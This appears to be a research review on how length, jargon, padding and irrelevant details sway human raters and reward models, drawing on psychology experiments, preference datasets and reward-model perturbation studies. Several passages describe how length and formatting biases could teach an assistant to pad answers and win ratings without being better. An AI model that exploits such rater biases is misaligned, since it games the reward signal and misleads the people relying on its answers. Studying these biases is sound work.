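Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read. According to the theory, people notice the ease or effort but not its source, and they mistake it for a property of the text, such as its truth. In the classic test, researchers change only how a sentence looks, so its content cannot explain any difference in how people judge it.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared in easy-to-read dark blue or red, and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

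This result appears in many accounts of human bias, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect on how true people think it is, about 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies. The colour effect may not exist. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them true more often. A meta-analysis that added these studies to the published ones suggested that the effect is less robust than researchers had thought. A related finding, that people more readily believe trivia in concrete wording than in abstract wording, was also not reproduced in a registered replication.

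Even where ease of reading affects belief, training can reverse the effect. In 2007 Unkelbach asked participants whether easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", were true or false, and told them after each answer whether they were right. All the true statements appeared in faint colours and all the false ones in clear colours. When participants then assessed difficult statements without feedback, they judged the faint ones more likely to be true. This suggests that people learn from experience how ease relates to truth, and in everyday experience true statements are probably more familiar than false ones.

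Changing the vocabulary is closer to what happens in an AI answer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent, and 86.4 percent said they had. There was some reason to think this would work. Students who use long words get higher exam grades, and a reader who assumes that writers express themselves as simply as they can might conclude that a difficult text contains difficult ideas. Oppenheimer's first three experiments tested whether the strategy works.

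In the first experiment, 71 students read an excerpt from a personal statement and decided whether to admit the applicant to graduate study in English. Oppenheimer left some excerpts unchanged. In others, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Combining the decision with the student's confidence gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1. The altered excerpts scored lower largely because students found them harder to understand, as the fluency account predicts.

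Substituting words from a thesaurus produces clumsy prose, so the altered excerpts may have been rated lower because they were worse writing. Oppenheimer's second experiment therefore used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Among students who knew the author's name, those who read the simpler translation rated his intelligence at 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the more complex one. Without the name, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. In the third experiment, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in the abstract of a sociology dissertation with short ones, again by a mechanical rule. If clumsy substitution had caused the first result, the simplified abstract should have done worse too, but its author was rated 4.80 for intelligence, against 4.26 for the original.

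The design is clever, but the results are borderline. Oppenheimer describes all three main results as statistically significant, but the statistics he gives correspond to two-sided p-values of roughly 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording made no difference. All three results point the same way, which adds some support, but they come from samples of 71, 39 and 85 students. Anyone relying on a human dislike of long words would want better evidence.

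Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020) describes a series of Ohio State University studies suggesting that jargon puts readers off well beyond the passage that contains it. Readers' motivation may matter here, as it does for length. *Don't dumb it down*, on COVID-19 messages, sets out the argument that readers who want the information will focus on the substance and pay less attention to the style.

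Processing fluency predicts that readers will rate the egg answer lower if it uses jargon, because "coagulate the yolk proteins" takes more effort to read than "about ten minutes". A reward model that scores jargon higher would show the opposite of this human tendency.

A redundant restatement, by contrast, repeats the answer in plain words, and repetition tends to make statements seem truer. The experiments on repetition mostly use separate trivia statements, so it is a guess that the same effect occurs when a restatement directly follows the original. If it does, fluency effects would raise ratings for this kind of padding and lower them for another.

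In one of Oppenheimer's last two experiments, readers judged authors less intelligent when the font was hard to read. In the other, the text was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the author. Readers tried to allow for this but overcorrected, which left them biased in the other direction. Raters who are told about a bias may overcorrect in the same way.

### Seductive details and what readers learn

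The anecdote about the uncle's egg is easy to read and unlikely to pass for expertise. Education researchers have studied such "seductive details", which are interesting but unimportant facts, since 1989, when Garner, Gillingham and White gave adults and children texts containing them and found that they distracted from the main points.

In the best-known experiments, Harp and Mayer (1998) used a lesson on how lightning forms. Students who read a version with irrelevant illustrations remembered less of it and were worse at applying what they had learned to new problems (transfer), according to *The decorative images' seductive effect in e-learning depends on attentional inhibition* (González, Saux and Burin, 2019).

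Harp and Mayer considered three explanations. The details might draw attention away from the important sentences, interrupt the reader's effort to connect them, or call up the wrong background knowledge. For example, a reader who starts with a story about someone struck by lightning might organize the whole lesson around injuries. They favoured the third explanation because the details did more harm at the beginning of the lesson than at the end. Later studies had mixed results on whether position matters, and several supported the distraction explanation. In one experiment that tracked eye movements, people who looked longer at the irrelevant pictures understood less of the text.

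If position matters, it matters for padded answers too. An anecdote at the start of an answer could lead the reader to expect a different kind of answer, but if it comes at the end, the cook already knows about the ten minutes.

The meta-analyses agree that seductive details, which are interesting but irrelevant, reduce learning slightly on average. *Keep it Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) combined 58 studies with more than 7,500 students and found that those who studied with seductive details learned less. Washington State University's summary, *Seductive details inhibit learning*, adds that the harm was greater when the detail was next to a relevant diagram or stayed in view throughout, and greater on paper than on a screen. Most of the lessons lasted only six to twelve minutes, so it is unclear how far the result applies to an ordinary class. This limit matters less for AI answers,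 since people read most of them in a minute or two.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, combined 177 results from 50 studies and estimated the effect of interesting but irrelevant details at g = −0.16. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within a group, with a correction for small samples. Here, it means that the average student who studied with the details would score at about the 44th percentile of students who studied without them. Comprehension suffered most, followed by recall and then transfer. The analysis attributes the harm mainly to extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort spent on material unrelated to the task. It found no significant role for the difficulty of the subject or the effort students put into understanding it.

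González and colleagues had 126 psychology students read texts of about 720 words online, some with five decorative pictures, such as a portrait of Galileo in a text about astronomy. On average, students answered 9.24 of 12 questions correctly with the pictures and 9.54 without them, a difference of less than a third of a question. In a second study with harder texts, the loss was mainly among students who did poorly on tests of ignoring distractions.

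Small effects like these are easy to produce by accident. A lesson with extra details is also longer, and the extra sentences may be harder or easier to read than the rest, so it differs from the plain lesson in several ways. In 2021, researchers in Michigan tried to avoid this problem by choosing additions according to how interesting and how important people found them, and matching them for word count and reading level. They gave 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics. Interesting details reduced learning only for students who had received a list of learning objectives, although the researchers had expected the objectives to help students ignore the details.

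Telling people to ignore the irrelevant parts has worked better, reducing the harm in a 2011 study that González and colleagues cite. Both results are weak evidence about raters, because each comes from a single experiment and remembering how continents move is a different task from comparing two answers. They may still be relevant, since a rating guideline resembles a set of objectives and can include a warning about irrelevant material.

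The role of prior knowledge is less clear here than in the research on length. In *Seductive Details*, Sundararajan (2018) gave 169 people material with four proportions of irrelevant content and found that people who already knew more about the subject learned more at every proportion. *The Paradox of Seduction by Irrelevant Details*, a field study of trainees, found that the details distracted people who started with little knowledge and improved the attention of those who started with a lot.

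The experiments measured how much students learned and did not ask anyone to rate the lesson. The field study comes closest to measuring approval, because it also recorded how trainees felt. Jokes, stories and video clips reduced trainees' negative feelings, which indirectly helped them learn, but also led them to spend less time reviewing the material, which hurt their learning. Poor results were also less likely to make trainees drop out of a module if it contained seductive details. A reader can therefore enjoy a text more and learn less from it. If raters respond to the enjoyment, the anecdote about the uncle could raise a rating even though it makes the cooking time harder to remember.

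### Irrelevant science and satisfaction with explanations

Research on irrelevant neuroscience comes closer to the rater's task, because participants score explanations directly. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described well-known psychological findings and asked people how satisfying they found an explanation of each. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a reason, such as the difficulty of setting aside one's own knowledge. A bad one was circular, such as that people make this mistake because they are poor at judging what others know. Half of the explanations of each kind also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

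Ordinary adults preferred good explanations to bad ones, but they also rated explanations higher when they mentioned the brain. This raised ratings most for circular explanations, apparently by hiding their flaws. Students taking an introductory neuroscience course reacted in much the same way, and still did after a semester of teaching. Mentioning the brain did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it made good ones less satisfying to them.

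Here the same sentence raised ratings from novices and lowered them from experts. Two companies could therefore give raters the same instructions and still collect preference data with opposite biases about technical padding, if one hired general raters and the other hired specialists.

The explanations that mentioned the brain were also longer, so some of the effect might have come from length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins examined this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015). They found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying to people. This is more direct evidence of a length preference in ratings than the persuasion experiments provide, although comparing long and short explanations was not a pure test of padding.

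In another of the 2015 studies, participants saw a good explanation and a bad one together and chose between them, as raters do with a preference pair. They usually picked the good one, but had trouble when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Side-by-side comparison stopped people from preferring the smaller set in Hsee's dinnerware experiment, but it did not stop irrelevant material from influencing their choice of explanation. This may be because recognizing that a brain scan is irrelevant takes more knowledge than recognizing a broken plate.

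The basic result has held up fairly well. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues found it again in 2015, and Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported in 2016 that it extends to other sciences. People preferred explanations that referred to a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation, even when the reference didn't help explain anything. A related earlier finding, that a picture of a brain made an article's reasoning seem better, has held up much less well. Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to reproduce it in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found that the picture had little or no effect.

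Readers penalize long words in Oppenheimer's experiments but reward irrelevant science in Weisberg's. Earlier studies of jargon conflict in the same way, according to Cruz and Lombrozo's *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*. To find out when jargon helps, they ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants, published in 2025 as *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying. Laypeople assumed that the terms they could not follow filled gaps in explanations that would otherwise have seemed incomplete. Lombrozo says that jargon can "support illusions of understanding", and Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) notes that it can conceal circular reasoning and banalities.

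This accounts for much of the conflict. The personal statements in Oppenheimer's experiment were not missing an explanation that long words could seem to supply, so the long words only made them harder to read. It also gives a more specific prediction for AI answers. Jargon should do little to improve ratings of "about ten minutes, then put it in cold water", because the cook can see that the answer is complete. It should help a vague answer about why yolks turn green more, because the reader cannot tell whether the technical terms amount to a reason. But technical vocabulary does not explain the whole effect, because in the 2015 experiments a plain reference to the brain worked about as well as neuroscience jargon.

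Cruz and Lombrozo also found that participants gave less inflated ratings to poor explanations with jargon when they first tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. These participants also became more accurate about their own ability to explain it. Perhaps writing an explanation shows people which step is difficult, and they then look for that step in the text they are rating. A rater could also write an explanation before reading two AI answers, though this would take far longer than a quick comparison.

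### Predictions for a padded answer

Apart from dilution, which the table includes for comparison, these biases depend heavily on what the padding consists of and who is reading it.

| Bias | What the experiments measured | Predicted effect on a padded answer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution effect | Predictions and judgments about people and products | Lower for a good answer, higher for a poor one |
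| Length heuristic | Change of opinion, perceived expertise | Higher, mostly when the rater knows or cares little about the topic |
| Processing fluency | Belief in statements, perceived intelligence of the writer | Lower for jargon, possibly higher for a plain restatement |
| Seductive details | Comprehension, recall and transfer | Unclear: lower if the detail distracts, higher if the rater enjoys it |
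| Irrelevant science or jargon | Satisfaction with an explanation | Higher from non-experts, especially for a poor explanation; no gain from experts, and lower for a good explanation that cites irrelevant science |

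## What preference datasets and records of raters show

The experiments on length, fluency and irrelevant detail mostly asked people to judge proposals, authors and explanations. Preference datasets instead record raters' choices between AI answers, often across thousands of comparisons. Raters tend to choose the longer answer. But nobody controlled how the answers differed, so the longer one may be padded or may be better.

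### What people reward and what they say they want

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations from late 2023 between 21 language models and about 1,400 crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them, then held up to seven conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same question, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

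Chen and colleagues used these records to compare people's stated priorities with what they rewarded. They studied seven priorities from the survey: that answers be creative, well written, factual, safe, helpful and open to several viewpoints, and that they reflect the person's values. The survey had no questions about length or formatting.

For each of 29,347 answers, the researchers computed twelve features. Seven were rough stand-ins for the surveyed priorities. For helpfulness, for example, they measured how close the answer was in meaning to the question. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They then fitted this model:

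$$\text{rating} = c + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_{12} x_{12} + m + q + e$$

Each conversation has its own constant c, which accounts for whatever its answers have in common, such as an easy question or a generous rater. The terms m and q account for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen, and e is the remaining error. Each x measures one of the twelve features relative to the other answers in the conversation. Its weight b is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature when the other features stay the same.

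| Feature | Surveyed priority it stands in for | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the question | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| No cut-offs, repetition or invented dialogue | Good writing | 1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safety | 0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | Factuality | −0.51 |
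| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Of the twelve features, length had the largest weight, although it did not appear in the survey. That weight was modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a question. Together, the features raised the share of variation the model explained from 19.5 to 25.6 percent, so other factors accounted for most of the variation in ratings.

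Participants did mention length when they could comment freely. Chen and colleagues found that 32 percent praised detail at least once and 12 percent praised brevity, while 24 percent asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7 percent asked for shorter ones. These figures come from a search for typical phrases. A check against a human coder suggested that the search missed about four in five requests, so the true percentages are probably higher.

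The comments matched behaviour fairly well. People who asked for shorter answers in their earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. How they ranked the seven priorities did not predict the weight they gave to length.

Participants thought longer answers were more factual and covered more viewpoints, which may be one reason for this. The longer answers may really have contained more facts, or participants may have inferred quality from length, much as readers in Wood and colleagues' experiment thought a speaker was more expert when the interview was wordier. In either case, someone who asks for factual answers could favor long ones without noticing any conflict.

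The answers in PRISM were also very short, with a median of 57 words, and a length limit cut off about 13 percent of them mid-sentence. Many may have been too short to be useful. Lengthening an answer from 40 words to 80 probably adds useful content, so these ratings are weak evidence that people would like a 400-word answer padded to 800.

The measure based on numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was, so it probably did not capture information density as readers experience it. Its negative weight is therefore only weak evidence that raters reward the amount of information in an answer but not its density, and so would barely penalize padding.

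The weight on length also varied from person to person. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 percent of participants preferred shorter answers, all else equal. The weight was higher for longer questions and in conversations about controversial topics, where there may be more to say.

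### Separating style from substance

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public leaderboard, which uses the same Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models. In August 2024 the site introduced "style control", a way of ranking models that allows for differences in how they write. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds style to the usual formula:

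$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

The two β terms are the strengths of the models. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and each γ shows how much that difference affects the vote. For length, the difference is relative to the total:

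$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

L is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart.

As an invented example, suppose model A wins 70 percent of votes against model B when its answer is twice as long as B's, and 50 percent when its answer is half as long. The regression attributes this gap to length and estimates that A would win about 60 percent if the answers were equally long. If A writes the longer answer nine times out of ten, its actual win rate is 68 percent. Style control therefore lowers A's score, because part of its win rate came from writing longer answers. In practice, the regression estimates a single effect of length from the votes on all models.

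Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect and that formatting was secondary. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

These changes do not prove that voters were biased. Whichever model knows more about a question may write the longer answer, and the regression would then attribute to length an effect that came from knowledge. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question on which a model explains its steps, which makes the answer both longer and better. Style control could then take away credit the model deserved. They propose randomized trials to measure the effect of length properly.

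PRISM allows a somewhat stricter comparison. After the opening question, participants chose between two answers that the same model had written to the same message, so differences between models could not explain the choice. Longer answers still got higher ratings, but the weight on length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. One answer may still have been longer because it included something useful.

Arena later extended style control to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some users ask a model to insult them. In PRISM, by contrast, positive sentiment had almost no effect once length and the other features were held fixed. Arena's win rates by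 tone are not adjusted in this way, so they may partly reflect which models tend to write cheerfully.

Arena still maintains style-controlled results for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that a top-ten model was missing from the published dataset, and the site's staff then updated the dataset by hand.

A dispute arose in April 2025 because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard that differed from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare the two versions' answers to the same questions. That model marked the leaderboard version as more verbose in nearly every pair, and also as more enthusiastic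 and more heavily formatted. Meta's developers may not have aimed for verbosity when they tuned this version for preference.

### Experts, other raters and GPT-4 on the same answers

Findeis and colleagues also studied which traits go with winning in several preference datasets. For each pair, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which answer showed a trait more. The researchers then calculated a "strength" for each trait:

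$$\text{strength} = \frac{p - 0.5}{0.5} \times \text{relevance}$$

Here p is how often humans choose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on that trait. A strength of 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the choice, and a strength of 1 means humans always choose the answer with more of it.

The strengths are easier to interpret as the success rate of a simple rule. A rule that always picks the more verbose answer, and tosses a coin when neither is more verbose, will match a share of human choices equal to (1 + strength) / 2. In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, verbosity had a strength of 0.16, so the rule would match about 58 percent of votes. Structured formatting had a similar strength, 0.17. Factual correctness, as Gemini judged it, had a strength of only 0.11, although a language model can probably tell which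 answer is longer more reliably than which is correct.

Voters rejected concise answers less consistently than they favored verbose ones, with a strength of −0.09. If "concise" had just meant "shorter", the figure should have been close to −0.16. A long answer can still be concise if it covers a lot, so voters may object less to economical wording than to missing content. The difference may also exist only because Gemini found conciseness harder to judge.

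The most useful comparison comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and the language model GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers. Differences in the answers therefore cannot explain why one group favoured length more than another. The table shows how strong these preferences were, with a range where the two sets of human labels differed.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
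|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

The experts, the non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favoured the same traits. Always picking the more verbose answer would match about 65 percent of the experts' choices, and about 69 percent of the non-experts' and of GPT-4 Turbo's. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the non-experts and the model may rely on simpler rules of thumb than the experts do.

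That explanation fits the length heuristic, which should be strongest in people who know least about the topic. But expertise seems to weaken each of the four preferences by about 15 percent. If experts had specifically learned to discount length, the effect of verbosity should have fallen more than the others. Experts may give more weight to qualities other than these traits, such as correctness, or their choices may be less consistent.

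### Different datasets, different preferences

Measuring a fixed list of traits can miss preferences that nobody thought to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words after seeing examples, and another checked the descriptions against new pairs.

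Finally, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed. Predicting the winning answer from the features achieved about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a reward model trained on the same labels achieved, so the features capture much of what such a model learns. The researchers left out questions with a clearly correct answer, such as mathematics problems. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

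| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Examples of effects on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions, +7; uncertainty or deflection, −14 |
| PRISM | Participants rating answers to their own questions | Neutral, formal tone, +9; definite opinions instead of neutrality, −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | Headings, lists and bold text, +19; refusing a request, −31 |
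| Community Alignment | Human annotators | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset, +17; emphasis on sustainability, −34 |
| Reddit | Forum users, through upvotes | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, +10; informal language, +7 |

People supplied the labels in all five datasets, but under different conditions. The Reddit data compare comments written by forum users, not AI answers, and the label marks the comment that received at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Other well-known datasets contain no human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that UltraFeedback, which is widely used, consists of AI-generated feedback.

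Formatting had a large effect in Chatbot Arena even with length held fixed, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that it was secondary. This may be partly because the studies measured formatting differently. Li and colleagues counted headings, lists and bold passages, while Movva and colleagues' feature captured heavy formatting as a whole. The votes also came from different periods.

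Length itself seems to matter less in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) took reward models trained on this dataset and added measures of length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the question. Each had a weak effect on its own, but combinations mattered more. A human length bias measured on Chatbot Arena may therefore not predict the labels in other datasets well.

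The effect of humour varied even more. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, perhaps because people browsing a forum may want entertainment, while paid annotators have usually been told to pick the more helpful answer. These mixed results match the uncertainty in research on seductive details, where a reader can enjoy a digression and still learn less. The feature describes jokes that replace advice, so the results do not show how raters would treat a good answer with a joke at the end.

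The sustainability result bears most directly on irrelevant content. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly disliked answers that emphasized environmentally friendly options. Their politics are unlikely to explain this, since 75 percent placed themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. The raters therefore seem to have noticed off-topic material and marked it down.

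This still differs from adding the ostrich fact to the egg answer. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model instructed to write four responses with diverse values. An answer that recommends eco-friendly hotels leaves out other hotels, so annotators may have disliked what was missing as much as what was there. Since the analysis held length fixed, it does not show whether annotators would prefer a plain answer to a longer one with an extra sentence about the environment.

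Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalize content about sustainability in general. It could then give a low score to a good answer about reducing household waste.

Annotators also disagreed about style. On average, those in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learns only the average will be wrong about what these people prefer, even if none of the labels was a mistake.

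### What raters read, skip and reread

Choices alone do not show whether a rater noticed the irrelevant part of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read while they compared answers. They blurred the text, and raters had to move the mouse over the words to make them readable. This method works over the internet, and earlier research found that it gives results similar to eye tracking.

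The experiment used 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The 300 raters were native English speakers, and each received $3 for completing a short tutorial and judging ten pairs. Three raters judged each pair. The winning answers averaged 142 words and the losing ones 130, a small difference given how much the lengths varied, although the researchers had excluded the longest tenth of the items.

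Raters reread something in 54 percent of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38 percent of cases, to the rejected answer in 25 percent and to the question in 26 percent. Among raters who reread anything, 74 percent finished by reading the answer they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. Spending more time on an answer may also have made them like it more.

Rereading was associated with higher agreement between raters, while long reading times and frequent moving back and forth were associated with lower agreement. Agreement was probably lower in those cases because difficult pairs take longer to judge and also divide people, so hurrying raters would not necessarily make them agree more.

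One example suggests that odd, irrelevant phrases attract attention. A user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. The rater lingered on the mention of a weapon and then chose that answer. In another example, a rater spent less time on an assistant's wordy reply about egg yolks than on the user's questions. These are single examples, and de Langis and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant phrases generally hold attention longer than relevant ones. A long look also doesn't imply approval, since people may stop at a phrase because it makes no sense.

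More generally, raters were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. Irrelevant text can dilute a judgment only if someone reads it, so an ostrich fact at the end of a long answer might do no harm. But raters can see how long an answer is without reading all of it, and in this experiment the length of the blurred text was visible from the start. If raters take length as a sign of quality, padding at the end could raise an answer's rating even if no one reads it.

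## Experiments that insert irrelevant text and measure the model's response

Preference datasets rarely show whether raters prefer longer answers for their length or for their additional content. Researchers can separate the two effects more directly in a reward model by scoring an answer, adding irrelevant text and scoring it again. Scoring the first version does not affect the second score.

### Adding text to one answer or to both

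Suppose a reward model scores the good answer about eggs, "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water", at 2.0. It scores a bad answer, "About three minutes", which would leave the yolk runny, at 0.5. The reward margin is 1.5, so the model predicts that a rater would prefer the good answer 82 percent of the time.

The next step is to add the sentence about the ostrich to the good answer only. The score change is the answer's new score minus its original score. If the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the model rewards padding, as people do when they use the length heuristic.

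An experimenter can test for dilution by adding the sentence to both answers and checking whether the margin shrinks. If the good answer's score falls to 1.6 and the bad one's rises to 0.7, the margin shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9, and the predicted preference for the good answer drops to 71 percent. The human experiments measured dilution as movement towards a neutral point, such as a grade average of 3.0. Reward scores have no neutral point, but measuring the change in margin doesn't require one.

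The two measurements are related. If Δ is the score change for each answer, then

$$\text{margin shrinkage} = \Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}}$$

In the example, this is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. A length bonus that is the same for every answer cancels out, so a model can have a strong length bias and no margin shrinkage. The table shows three invented models, with the ostrich sentence added to both answers.

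| Invented model | Good answer | Bad answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bonus only | 2.0 → 2.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Dilution only | 2.0 → 1.6 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 1.5 → 0.9 |
| Length bonus and dilution | 2.0 → 1.9 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 0.9 |

The last model has two biases that nearly cancel for good answers and add up for bad ones. Someone who padded only the good answer would therefore find a change of just −0.1 and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores padding.

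Many experiments report neither measurement. They report ranking accuracy, which is how often the better answer gets the higher score, and this can miss dilution completely. Suppose a model averages, the relevant material in each answer has total weight W, and the padding is a neutral item with weight v. Then

$$\text{margin with padding} = \frac{W}{W + v} \times \text{margin without padding}$$

The fraction is always positive, so the better answer keeps the higher rating. In the earlier example, ratings of 8 and 2 became 6.5 and 3.5, which halved the gap but didn't change the ranking.

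Smaller margins would still affect what an assistant learns in training. Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling β, the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the assistant would learn the right preferences more weakly. A length bonus would instead teach it to pad its answers.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Researchers can easily append an irrelevant sentence, such as one about ostriches, to an answer. But to make a whole answer wordier or more technical, they usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model tends to change other things too. It may correct the spelling or tidy the layout, and those changes may affect the reward model's score.

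Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel out many of these accidental changes by rewriting every answer twice. If an answer is short, the rewriter lengthens it, then shortens the lengthened version. The researchers compare the scores of these two rewrites and ignore the original. The rewriter corrects the spelling in both, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

They tested the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should make no difference to the score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. The rewriter made it start with a consonant and fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When the rewriter changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first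 rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. As the researchers added more errors, estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate, but those from two rewrites stayed near zero.

The measured benefit of length also shrinks when both answers being compared are rewrites. In one example, the reward model ArmoRM gave 0.134 to an answer listing the advantages of "ssd's" (solid-state drives), 0.174 to a lengthened version, and 0.163 to that version shortened again. The apparent benefit of length is 0.040 when the lengthened version is compared with the original, but 0.010 when it is compared with the reshortened one. Across the eight randomly chosen examples that Reber and colleagues print for length, the average benefit falls from 0.019 to 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the bias, but they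 show how much of it can come from the rewriting.

The method assumes that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that each adds the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature under study. Correcting spelling probably meets the first assumption. Changing length is less likely to, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. In the experiments, the rewriter was told to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, but it can hardly do that without changing the content.

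Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave much larger effects of length than rewriting twice did, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simpler comparison. They also distinguish the effect of lengthening short answers from that of shortening long ones, because the two can differ substantially. For example, lengthening a short answer might raise its score more than shortening a long one would lower it.

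These estimates average over good and bad answers, so they could hide dilution. Running the method separately on good and bad answers would reveal it.

### Meaningless strings, links and leftover code

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) added text to both answers. They started from RewardBench, a public test that pairs each prompt with two answers, one known to be better, and altered its prompts and answers in 28 ways. They then measured how each change affected the ranking accuracy of ten highly ranked models. Seven score each answer on its own. The other three are language models that read both answers together and name the better one, much as LLM judges do, but their developers trained them for the task.

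The table gives the loss of ranking accuracy in percentage points for the changes that add text. A minus sign means that accuracy improved.

| Change | Seven scoring models | Three comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Random social media handle | −9 to 2 | 0 |
| Random link | −5 to 2 | 0 |
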